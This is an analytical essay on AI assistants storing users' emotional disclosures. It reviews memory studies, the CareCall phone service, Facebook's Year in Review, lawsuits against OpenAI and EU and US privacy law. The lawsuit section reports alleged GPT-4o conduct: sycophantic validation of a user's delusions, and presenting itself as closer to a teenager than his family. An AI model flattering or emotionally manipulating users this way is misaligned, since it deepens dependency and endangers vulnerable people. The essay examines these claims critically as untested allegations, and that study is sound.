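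The follow-up, *Technology-Mediated Memory*, examined whether storing a feeling interferes with recovery from it. Konrad, Isaacs and Whittaker (2016) argued that human memory edits the past in ways that make it more positive, and that a detailed record of what people "actually did and felt" could disrupt this editing. They gave Echo to 64 people for a month and collected over 3,200 recordings and reflections, or about 50 per person. The app changed how people remembered, but in ways that still helped them. Their well-being improved, and the benefits lasted. When participants went back to a bad event, they wrote about it more positively than they had at the time.

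This is the best evidence here against the interference argument. People saw their original words about a bad day and still came to see the day differently. The old entry may even have made this easier by giving them something to compare their current view with.

The trial also showed a problem with using such entries as evidence. Some participants described events positively from the start because they knew they would reread the entries, which they wouldn't expect to do with ratings given to a researcher. If the woman who left her job had used Echo, her note for 3 March might have made her sound a little braver than she was.

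The benefit may not carry over to an AI assistant. Echo's users chose what to record, knew they would see it again and were the only intended readers. A person talking to an assistant usually wants help with something else. She may not know that the system has made a note, and so can't write with a later reading in mind, and she may next see the note in an answer about another subject. An average gain over a month of mostly ordinary entries could also hide a loss from the few very painful ones, and storing the feeling is most controversial for painful events.

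An assistant could easily copy the way Echo showed the user her old entry and kept it alongside the new one she added.

### A weekly phone call that remembered

CareCall, a South Korean telephone service, is much closer to a modern assistant. A language model calls people who live alone, usually once a week for two or three minutes, and asks how they are. Most are middle-aged or older and have low incomes. Local officials monitor the recordings and get in touch if someone seems unwell or repeatedly fails to answer.

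At first, the model had no record of earlier calls. In September 2022 its developers added a memory, in which a second model summarises what the person said about health, meals, sleep, pets and places visited. Feelings are not one of these topics. The system updates the summaries after each call, so it can remove "regular visit to a clinic due to leg pain" once the treatment is over.

Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*, compared 576 calls with 66 people who had the memory version and 676 calls with 81 people who didn't, all from the first ten weeks of use. They marked each exchange in which the person said something about a topic. These are some of the rates per 100 calls:

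| What the person expressed | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Details of a health problem | 59.4 | 26.9 |
| Details of treatment | 31.8 | 13.5 |
| Details of meals | 17.5 | 4.3 |
| Details of physical activity | 11.6 | 22.3 |
| Appreciation of the caller | 87.7 | 49.9 |

People with the memory version also disclosed more as the calls went on. Each additional time the model mentioned something from an earlier call was associated with 7.7% more detailed disclosures per call.

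The size of the difference is hard to interpret because the researchers couldn't assign people to the two versions at random. The groups came from different districts and used the service in different months. Jo and colleagues also dropped 27 people from the memory group because the model had never mentioned a memory to them. People who say little about their health give the system little to store, so this probably removed some of the quietest people from that group only. The memory version had also been trained further on example conversations that put health first, so some of the additional talk about health may have come from the model asking about it more often.

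People also talked less about physical activity. Each call was limited to 15 exchanges, so time spent on remembered illnesses left less for other topics. Jo and colleagues suggest that officials may have missed other parts of people's lives, including their mental well-being. An assistant that stores feelings could steer conversations in the same way, by returning to last month's sadness when the user would otherwise have talked about her garden.

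### Remembered illnesses, dogs and blood pressure tablets

Jo and colleagues also interviewed nine users of the memory version, aged 61 to 81. Most liked being asked about something they had mentioned before. One was pleased to be asked how a clinic visit had gone. Another, whose toothache the model had remembered, said, "Even your family can't remember everything, can they?" In the recorded calls, a woman became animated when the model mentioned her dogs by name. These exchanges required only stored facts, not stored emotions, and users took the questions as a sign of care.

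The same kind of fact could also be unwelcome. The model asked an 86-year-old woman about her back pain in call after call and told her she would feel better in no time, although she kept replying that she was too old to improve. It asked another woman how her teeth were, though she had lost most of them years before. The notes on both women were accurate, but the system treated permanent conditions as temporary. An assistant makes the opposite mistake when it keeps "User is distressed" on record for months.

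Two of the men interviewed wanted the model to remember less. One took medication for high blood pressure and thought the model should ask whether he had taken his medication, without naming the kind. He often avoided detailed questions by saying he was doing all right, so in his case a more specific memory led him to disclose less.

The other man didn't want the model to mention past illness, because it reminded him of how he felt about his health. He wondered whether the machine could tell from his voice how he was, ask if he was all right when he sounded weak, and make jokes when he was more cheerful. He was asking the system to infer his emotions and respond to them during the call, without showing any knowledge of his past. One man's wish isn't enough to base a policy on, but it shows that people can object to a stored fact and still welcome a guess about their mood. It also matches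 the design suggested by the arithmetic on false labels, in which a detector influences the current conversation and stores nothing.

A third man, who said he had hardly anyone around him, sometimes stayed at home on Tuesday afternoons to avoid missing the call. This might be a healthy routine or the start of dependence, and the interviews don't show which. Disclosure doesn't clearly benefit the person either. A man who had angrily called the model an answering machine later told it, after it had asked about his back, that he took psychiatric medication. Officials could use such information to help him. He had agreed to the collection of his health information, though he may not have been thinking of officials when he mentioned the medication.

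### A confidant that forgets

The CareCall results suggest that people tell more to a machine that remembers them, but the opposite can happen with feelings. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) describes an experiment with a chatbot that presented itself either as a companion who remembered past conversations or as a stranger each time. Participants talked to one version on two days, once about emotional matters and once about factual ones. Those who started with emotions felt more comfortable confiding in the stranger, while those who started with facts enjoyed talking to the companion more. Some participants found the stranger anonymous and less judgemental, and said the companion could seem intrusive unless they had first got to know it through safer subjects.

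The two results are compatible because CareCall asked people about their legs and meals for weeks before anyone mentioned psychiatric drugs, whereas half the people in the experiment had to start by talking about their feelings. A sensible default might therefore be to leave early emotional remarks out of memory and offer to store such remarks later, once the user has some idea of how the assistant uses them.

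Users also react to how an assistant refers to a memory. Jo and colleagues describe earlier work by Cox and others on chatbots that mentioned what users had told them before. Users found a chatbot more engaging and intelligent when it quoted or paraphrased them, but they also worried more about privacy. When it referred to the past only indirectly, they doubted that it had understood. This is a problem for storing users' exact words, which are the most accurate record of a feeling but also the most unsettling to have read back. An assistant could keep "cried in the car afterwards" as the source of a note and still ask a user only how things have been since she left her job.

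*Remembering Is Not Enough* cites research by Zaman and Hoque in which the background a chatbot had built up in memory was useful for health advice, particularly for women in places with struggling public health systems and long waits. But most research on AI support for mental health covers a single session or a short period, so ten weeks of CareCall is comparatively long. In the few studies with follow-ups, earlier improvements shrank or disappeared.

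### Eric Meyer's year in review

In December 2014, Facebook invited its users to share a "Year in Review" made from their pictures. Eric Meyer, an American web designer, had avoided making one because his six-year-old daughter Rebecca had died of brain cancer that June. Facebook put a preview in his feed anyway. It showed her face surrounded by drawings of people at a party, captioned as what his year had looked like.

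Meyer described the experience in a blog post, *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty*. He didn't think anyone at Facebook had meant to hurt him. The feature suited people who'd had a good year, but its designers hadn't allowed enough for the others. He suggested that such software should show a preview only with people's permission, and shouldn't pick a picture until it's clear they want to see one.

The preview contained an event without its meaning. The case is a better argument for storing one more fact than for storing feelings, because "His daughter died in June" would have been reason enough to hold the picture back. An emotion label might have made things worse. Software that labels a photograph of a child when her father posts it could easily choose "joy". That label might have been right on the day, but by December it would have made the picture a stronger candidate for a cheerful review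 of the year.

A well-described case like this one can show that a certain harm is possible, and often how it came about. It can't show how common the harm is, because people rarely write widely read posts about reminders that were merely pleasant. Stuff (2021) gives a rough idea of the range of reactions. It describes interviews and focus groups with around 60 people about automated reminders such as Facebook's memories feature and Timehop, an app that resurfaces old posts. Some found the reminders creepy and invasive, while others were glad to recover experiences they had forgotten. The researchers also asked about the number of likes on a shared memory, which in some cases changed how people felt about the memory. A sadness score stored with a memory might have a similar effect.

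### Lawsuits that mention an assistant's memory

Meyer could see what Facebook had done, but it is much harder to tell how an assistant's memory influenced a long series of private conversations. Several lawsuits against OpenAI present this difficulty. A complaint is written by one side's lawyers to win the case, and it presents allegations that a court has not yet tested.

The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. His parents' lawyers, Edelson PC, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI launched GPT-4o with features designed to foster psychological dependency. They list first "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details", followed by human-like mannerisms, a tendency to affirm whatever the user felt and to prolong conversations, and constant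 availability.

When the family first sued, OpenAI expressed its "deepest sympathies" and said it was reviewing the filing (Los Angeles Times, 2025). In its answer to the court that November, the company denied causing his death and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

According to the complaint, ChatGPT told Adam that his brother knew only the side of him that he let his brother see, while it had seen "the darkest thoughts, the fear, the tenderness". If so, the model used what he had told it about his feelings to present itself as closer to him than his family, which is a more specific danger than storing a wrong label. But a model can write such a sentence without a memory feature, using what the user said earlier in the same conversation. The lawyers also blame several features together, so a finding that the product caused harm wouldn't by itself show how much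 the memory contributed.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI kept an emotional profile of a user and used it against him. Lines, who is 34 and has bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt in 2025 after weeks of believing he was Jesus Christ. His lawyers allege that OpenAI's systems stored everything he wrote and "built a psychiatric profile" of him so that GPT-4o could say whatever would keep him coming back.

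The exchanges they quote support a simpler explanation, sycophancy, at least as well. When Lines worried that he was "just in a crazy delusion", the model told him that doubt was part of the journey, a reply it could have produced from his message alone. The complaint itself quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". ChatGPT's background process for drawing on past chats dates from April 2025, but the crisis his lawyers describe took place mainly in February and March. What carried over between his conversations was therefore probably a list of saved entries like those in the audit. "Profile" might also refer to separate software that checks messages for signs of risk.

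Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a woman who died by suicide after confiding in GPT-4o for months. It contains nearly the same sentence, alleging that the company's systems tracked and stored every word and "profiled Alice". The same firm filed both complaints, so the repeated wording reflects how the lawyers understand the product rather than two independent observations of it.

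The lawyers also make the opposite complaint, that OpenAI failed to act on what its systems had recorded. In the Carrier case, they object that the company had her words on record and never alerted a crisis provider. The Raine family's lawyers allege that its systems tracked his decline and didn't stop it. Lines had told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and medication by the autumn of 2024. An assistant that kept this information and used it well would have had a reason to treat his religious messages the following March as possible signs of mania. Deleting the record would have removed the risk of misuse, but also this reason for concern.

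The entries that existed on each date and the text that the software gave the model before each reply could show which of these explanations is correct. Chat transcripts don't contain all of this evidence. OpenAI may hold the rest, and a court can order a company to hand over such records.

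## Privacy, consent and the law on retained emotional circumstances

When a court orders a company to hand over its logs, it may learn how a memory feature was working, but lawyers will also read things that a user may have told only a chatbot. She may object to their reading the record even if she typed every word and it is accurate, so better labels and retrieval would not resolve her objection.

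### A remark made for comfort and used for something else

The best-known account of this kind of objection is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). In her view, privacy means that information moves in ways that fit the setting it came from, not that it stays secret or that people control every fact about themselves. A patient expects her doctor to describe her symptoms to a specialist, but not to her employer.

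Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any movement of information by five features: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it moves, such as "in confidence". Changing any of these can break a norm. For example, defenders of street cameras argue that anyone walking past could see the same people. Nissenbaum replies that people on the street can see who is looking at them, while people on camera can't see who is watching.

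The woman who left her job wanted comfort when she told her assistant that she had cried in the car, much as she might have told a friend. If the assistant uses the remark in November, when she asks about a job at a rival firm, it probably breaks no norm, because the recipient is the same and a friend would bear the remark in mind too. It is less clear that the assistant should use it when she asks only for a cover letter, and the remark might even get into the letter. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a system drafts an email to a colleague using something a person said while seeking health advice.

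Advertising is a clearer violation. If the company uses her tears to work out what she might buy, it is like a friend who sells her confidences to a recruitment agency. She may get a useful advertisement, but she didn't speak on those terms.

If she were in a dispute with her former employer, its lawyers might want to show that she left willingly, and a note that she was relieved would help them. She would never have chosen to share it with them. But contextual integrity doesn't automatically rule out the disclosure, because courts have their own norms and can also demand diaries and letters. Unlike someone who keeps a diary, though, she may not have known she was creating a record.

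Nissenbaum compares data to a food chain, in which software produces higher-order information from lower-order information, and asks whether the norms for the original data are enough to govern what software infers from it. The same question applies to emotion labels. A user may choose to tell an assistant that she "cried in the car afterwards", but the label "emotionally fragile about work" is a different type of information, so permission to keep her words doesn't obviously cover the label.

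The theory is harder to apply where people don't yet share norms. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. Participants saw the assistant both as a listener that doesn't judge and as a company that holds data. Depending on which they had in mind, some told it more than they would tell people and others told it less. They had detailed expectations of the listener but much vaguer ones of the company.

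Whether an AI tool saves or shares data can strongly affect people's willingness to use it. Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind in which 60% of respondents would prefer an AI reader to a human one for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI reader if it shared the images with a technology company.

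### What consent can't settle

Companies usually respond to such objections by notifying users and letting them refuse. Nissenbaum criticises this approach because it allows any practice, as long as people were notified and had a choice. Four weaknesses of consent are especially serious for emotional remarks.

The timing of a request for consent can affect the answer. If the assistant asks "May I remember this?" while the user is still crying, she may agree because she wants the conversation to continue, or refuse because the question feels cold. Neither answer is strong evidence of what she would want on an ordinary day. The assistant could ask a day or two later instead, which makes little difference if the conversation is in her chat history anyway. She could also choose a general setting in advance, when she is calm, but she would then be deciding about remarks she hasn't made yet.

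She also can't foresee what a system will infer. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argues that clearer privacy policies can't solve this, because consent assumes that people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* quotes her as adding that people don't read such policies and realistically couldn't. Even a careful reader would struggle with an assistant's memory, because what it reveals depends on later entries. An entry about crying in March may mean little by itself, but together with later questions about sleeping badly in May and unpaid rent in June, it might suggest depression.

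Turning memory on by default makes this worse. According to Ireri, OpenAI did so when it extended the feature to free users, except in the EU, and advised people not to enter anything they wouldn't want remembered. This advice helps little if users can't predict what the system will infer from their words.

The user's consent doesn't cover other people either. A user might mention that her manager burst into tears and has been taking antidepressants since a divorce. The manager hasn't agreed to have this stored, and the assistant can't ask her without revealing the conversation. The assistant could leave other people's feelings out of memory, but this would be a loss to someone who uses it while caring for a depressed brother.

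Finally, deleting a remark may leave behind summaries that a system built from it. Some can be corrected by calculation. The DAM-LLM system, for example, keeps a weighted average of a user's sentiments. To remove one remark with score $c$ and strength $S$ from a stored score $p$ with total weight $W$, the software has to reverse the average:

$$p_{\text{without}} = \frac{Wp - Sc}{W - S}$$

In the coffee example, one complaint with a score of 0.1 and a strength of 0.8 lowered the positive score from 0.86 to about 0.83. Removing it gives:

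$$\frac{19.344 - 0.8 \times 0.1}{23.2 - 0.8} = 0.86$$

This restores the earlier score only if the system has kept the complaint's own score and strength, so it has to store a trace of every remark in case the user wants to delete it. There is no such formula for a written summary, so the developer has to rewrite it from the remaining sources, which requires knowing which summaries drew on the deleted remark.

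### Reasons to keep the circumstances anyway

Forgetting what users disclose can also burden them. The people whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed were relieved not to have to explain their disability in every conversation, even though the information sometimes turned up where it didn't belong. Someone who has told an assistant about a death may likewise be relieved not to have to explain it again. Retaining this information can be acceptable under Nissenbaum's theory, in which only inappropriate flows of information violate privacy.

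Constant requests for permission also weaken consent, because people learn to tap "yes" without reading. In a study by Taheri and colleagues, four of the eight participants who discussed switches for individual remarks didn't want them. The participants preferred to control where the assistant could use information, how long it kept it, who could see it and where it came from.

Asking for consent before saving every entry would have interrupted the average person with saved memories in the ChatGPT audit about 32 times, while asking only about entries on emotions would have interrupted them a little over twice. That is few enough requests for people to read, provided the software can tell which entries are emotional.

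A fact stored without its circumstances can also mislead, as when an assistant treats an escape from a bad job as a loss. The data minimisation principle in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary", which is more than the "store as little as possible" that people often take it to mean. A note that leads the assistant to the wrong conclusion may not be adequate.

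The interviews suggest a compromise. Participants mostly told assistants what they needed instead of naming their disability. Taheri and colleagues give the example of a person with an anxiety disorder who asks for constructive feedback rather than criticism. Similarly, an assistant could store "Prefers to hear the positives of a job first" if the user asks for that, without storing the reason. The note would be useful in November and would reveal much less to an advertiser or a court, but it wouldn't help the user remember how she felt in March.

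### When an emotion gets extra protection under the GDPR

The GDPR prohibits companies from storing or otherwise processing special categories of data, which include data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Emotions aren't a special category, so a record of someone's feelings gets this protection only if it reveals something in one of the categories. The health category covers information about a person's past, present or future physical or mental health.

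In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), the EU's Court of Justice considered how directly data must reveal a sensitive trait to receive special protection. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online. The declarations could name a spouse or partner, which might let readers deduce the person's sexual orientation.

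The court ruled that data that indirectly disclose a person's sexual orientation belong to a special category under the GDPR and so get extra protection. The argument against this was textual. The GDPR covers data "revealing" political opinions or religious beliefs, but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" seems to require a closer link. The court rejected this distinction, partly because the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal", and partly because a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of protecting especially sensitive information.

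Two years later, the CJEU applied the same reasoning to health in *Lindenapotheke* (2024). A pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon, and a competitor sued over the handling of customers' data. The court held that the customers' names, addresses and orders were health data, even though some customers might have been buying for someone else. It also held that the prohibition on processing such data applies whether or not the information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it.

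If an assistant stores an inference such as "User is depressed", the rule applies even if the label is wrong or the company never set out to diagnose anyone. The judgment also covers information about people other than the user, so a note about the manager's antidepressants would count as health data even though she has never used the assistant.

Ordinary sadness is harder to classify, and neither case was about emotions. An order for a medicine links a named person to the conditions it treats, but crying after a resignation doesn't point to an illness in the same way. A single note about it is therefore probably not health data, but a year of notes about crying, poor sleep and not wanting to get up probably is, because a reader could deduce depression from them together. "Emotionally fragile about work" falls between these two.

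Storing the circumstances of an emotion along with its label can make a record both more useful and more sensitive. Grief after a miscarriage reveals something about health, and guilt about leaving a church reveals something about religion, whereas the labels "grief" and "guilt" alone may reveal neither.

Other feelings are still personal data, which the GDPR also protects. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes the Budapest Bank case of 2022, in which the bank used AI to analyse emotions in recorded voices. Hungary's data protection authority didn't explicitly place the voice data in a special category, but it found that the bank had broken several of the GDPR's main rules and ordered it to stop analysing emotions.

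The rules on accuracy and purpose may be the most important of these general rules for an assistant's memory. Loomba and Leong point out that personal information must be accurate and up to date, and that people have a right to correct it. A user who felt relieved could therefore ask the company to correct the entry "sadness, 0.8". If the entry were "3 March: said she was relieved" and she now regretted the decision, she would have less reason to demand a change, because the entry would still be true of that day.

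The purpose limitation rule requires a company to collect data for specified purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with them. This resembles Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, but *Beyond Disclosure* notes that the two don't match perfectly. A company might define its purpose as "personalising answers", which would include both comforting the user in March and changing her cover letter in November. Under contextual integrity, these could still be different settings with different norms.

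If the record contains health data, the company will often need explicit consent. According to *Lindenapotheke*, the company must explain what it will do with the data in an "accurate, comprehensive and easily understandable manner". This is difficult when the company doesn't know what a future model will infer.

### Typed words and tone of voice under the EU AI Act

The EU also has an AI Act, which regulates emotion recognition but defines it narrowly. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text, which defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data, such as facial images, come from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

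The content of a typed message isn't biometric data, so an assistant that reads "I cried in the car" and stores "sadness, 0.8" is not an emotion recognition system under this definition. If it infers the same sadness from the sound of the user's voice, it probably is. Typing speed may also count, because it is a behavioural characteristic. This is an odd result for anyone concerned about what the assistant remembers, since the stored label could be identical in all three cases.

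One reason for the distinction is that people have less control over their faces and voices than over their words. The Act's preamble also cites doubts about the scientific basis and reliability of emotion recognition. But software can misread text too, and a typed conversation may reveal far more about why someone is upset than their voice does.

The strictest rule is a ban on AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission interprets it in its guidelines as covering only inferences from such data. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* lists inferring emotions from written text as an example of what falls outside the ban. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could interpret the ban differently.

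A commercial version of AffectAura that labelled an office worker's feelings from her face, posture and skin would break the EU ban. Calling it a well-being tool wouldn't exempt it, since the Future of Privacy Forum reports that the medical exception doesn't cover general monitoring of stress or burnout. Under the guidelines, the ban wouldn't apply to an employer's chatbot that inferred from typed messages that an employee dreads coming to work, but the GDPR still would.

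The ban doesn't cover ordinary customers. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) notes that chatbots are allowed to detect customers' emotions from keystrokes or voice messages. Systems that detect emotions from biometric data are classed as high-risk under the Act and must meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight.

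An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 changed when these duties begin but left the definition of emotion recognition and the workplace ban unchanged. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028. The earlier deadline, 2 December 2027, applies to emotion recognition.

The duty to tell people about emotion recognition has applied since 2 August 2026, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms, and the amendment didn't postpone it. Under European Commission guidelines (2026), organisations must inform people by the first time the system is used on them. This includes software that analyses recordings afterwards, so a company that ran an emotion detector over old voice chats would also have to tell users. The notice needn't include the reason for using the system, and giving notice doesn't make an illegal use lawful.

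Two other bans don't depend on biometric data, so they could apply to an emotional profile based on text. One prohibits AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, if this distorts someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Losing a job might count as an economic situation, and severe depression could be a disability, but sadness itself isn't listed.

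The other prohibits some social scoring. It covers systems that evaluate people over time by their behaviour or personality, including inferred traits, if the score leads to worse treatment in settings unrelated to where the data came from. That condition is close to contextual integrity. For example, the ban might stop a landlord from rejecting a tenant because a system used a chatbot's records to score her as emotionally unstable. Neither ban would stop the assistant from storing the profile.

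### American law and advertising

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy, mainly binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it doesn't normally cover what someone tells a general-purpose chatbot. Protection therefore depends heavily on which state the user lives in.

California's privacy law, the CCPA, gives people a right to correct their data. Loomba and Leong note that the law also treats inferences as personal information when a company uses them to profile a consumer. It could therefore cover an emotion label even if the user never stated the feeling.

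Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, defines health data to include mental health information and any health information that a company infers from other data with an algorithm. A company needs consent to collect such data unless they are necessary for a service the person requested. An assistant's memory might qualify as part of that service, but selling a list of distressed users wouldn't, and the Act requires a separate signed authorisation for sales.

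Laws on companion chatbots have focused on crises rather than stored information about users' feelings. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, defines an AI companion partly as a system that retains information from earlier sessions to personalise the relationship. But it mainly requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users that they aren't talking to a person. California's law, in effect since January 2026, also requires a protocol for suicidal thoughts, with extra protections for children. As passed, neither law limited how long a company could keep a user's remark about loneliness.

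The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as a company promising not to store sensitive remarks and then storing them. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to provide information about their companion chatbots, such as how they use or share what people say in conversations. Such orders don't accuse a company of breaking the law.

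The gaps in these rules matter most in advertising. In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise content and advertisements in most regions. It gave the harmless example that someone who discusses hiking might see advertisements for hiking boots. Meta said it wouldn't use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation or several other sensitive topics to show advertisements.

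That list closely resembles the GDPR's special categories, and neither mentions emotions. If a user writes that she has panic attacks, the exclusion for health should apply. If she writes that she cried in her car after leaving her job, it might not, and the remark could lead to advertisements for career coaching or loans. The announcement doesn't show that Meta targets people by their sadness, but a company can keep a promise about sensitive topics and still use a remark that someone made only to get comfort.

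### Comparing the safeguards

Developers and lawmakers have several ways to reduce these problems, but each has a cost:

| Safeguard | What it helps with | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Asking before writing | Entries that nobody requested | Interruptions, and unreliable answers during distress |
| Expiry dates | Old feelings that the model treats as current | Notes that could later correct the user's own memory |
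| Keeping the user's words without a label | Wrong guesses about what she felt | A more intimate record if somebody else obtains it |
| Visible entries | Mistakes that she can recognise | Time, and unwanted reminders |
| Separate storage | Feelings that turn up in unrelated tasks | Useful connections between parts of her life |
| A ban on secondary use | Advertising and other uses she didn't expect | Revenue, and some uses that might help her |

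An expiry date can apply to only part of an entry. The assistant could keep "3 March: user left her job" and, after a few months, delete the remark about crying unless she chose to keep it. None of the research points to a particular period, and some feelings last for years. The date must also apply to any summary that draws on the remark, or a description such as "emotionally fragile about work" will remain after the evidence for it has been deleted.

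Keeping the user's words avoids a false label today, but the company could still create one later by running a new emotion detector over the stored text. This safeguard therefore works best with a rule about what the company may do with that text.

Showing users their saved memories helps only if they can see everything that affects the answers. In *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, Joshi (2025) asked ChatGPT what it knew about her personal life, and its reply didn't fully match the list of saved memories. She also found that a stored preference didn't reliably change its behaviour. A user who corrects an entry may therefore be unable to tell whether the correction made any difference.

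Joshi favours separate storage, in which a user could tell the assistant to recall health conversations only when she asks for health advice, and never at work. Products already do something similar with projects, which Ireri describes as having their own memory, separate from the user's general memory. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) explains why this could work better than a warning. Existing remedies usually give the model one flat list of memories and leave it to work out which are relevant. With separate storage, the model can't misuse memories that the assistant hasn't retrieved.

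However, some facts belong in more than one compartment, as the resignation belongs under both work and feelings. An assistant that stores a husband's death only under "grief" might not check there when his widow asks for a restaurant, and could suggest an anniversary dinner. Sharing the event itself across compartments and restricting only what she said about her feelings would partly solve this.

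A ban on secondary use is the only safeguard in the table that doesn't depend on the user noticing or understanding anything, so it best answers Nissenbaum's criticism of notice and choice. However, it can be hard to decide which uses are secondary. Advertising clearly is, and career advice the user requested probably isn't. Checking old remarks for signs of suicide risk is harder to classify, because the user may not expect it but it could save their life. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a company was complying.

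A company's promise would not stop a court from ordering the release of a record. Deleting the record would, but a court can also block deletion. In 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case.
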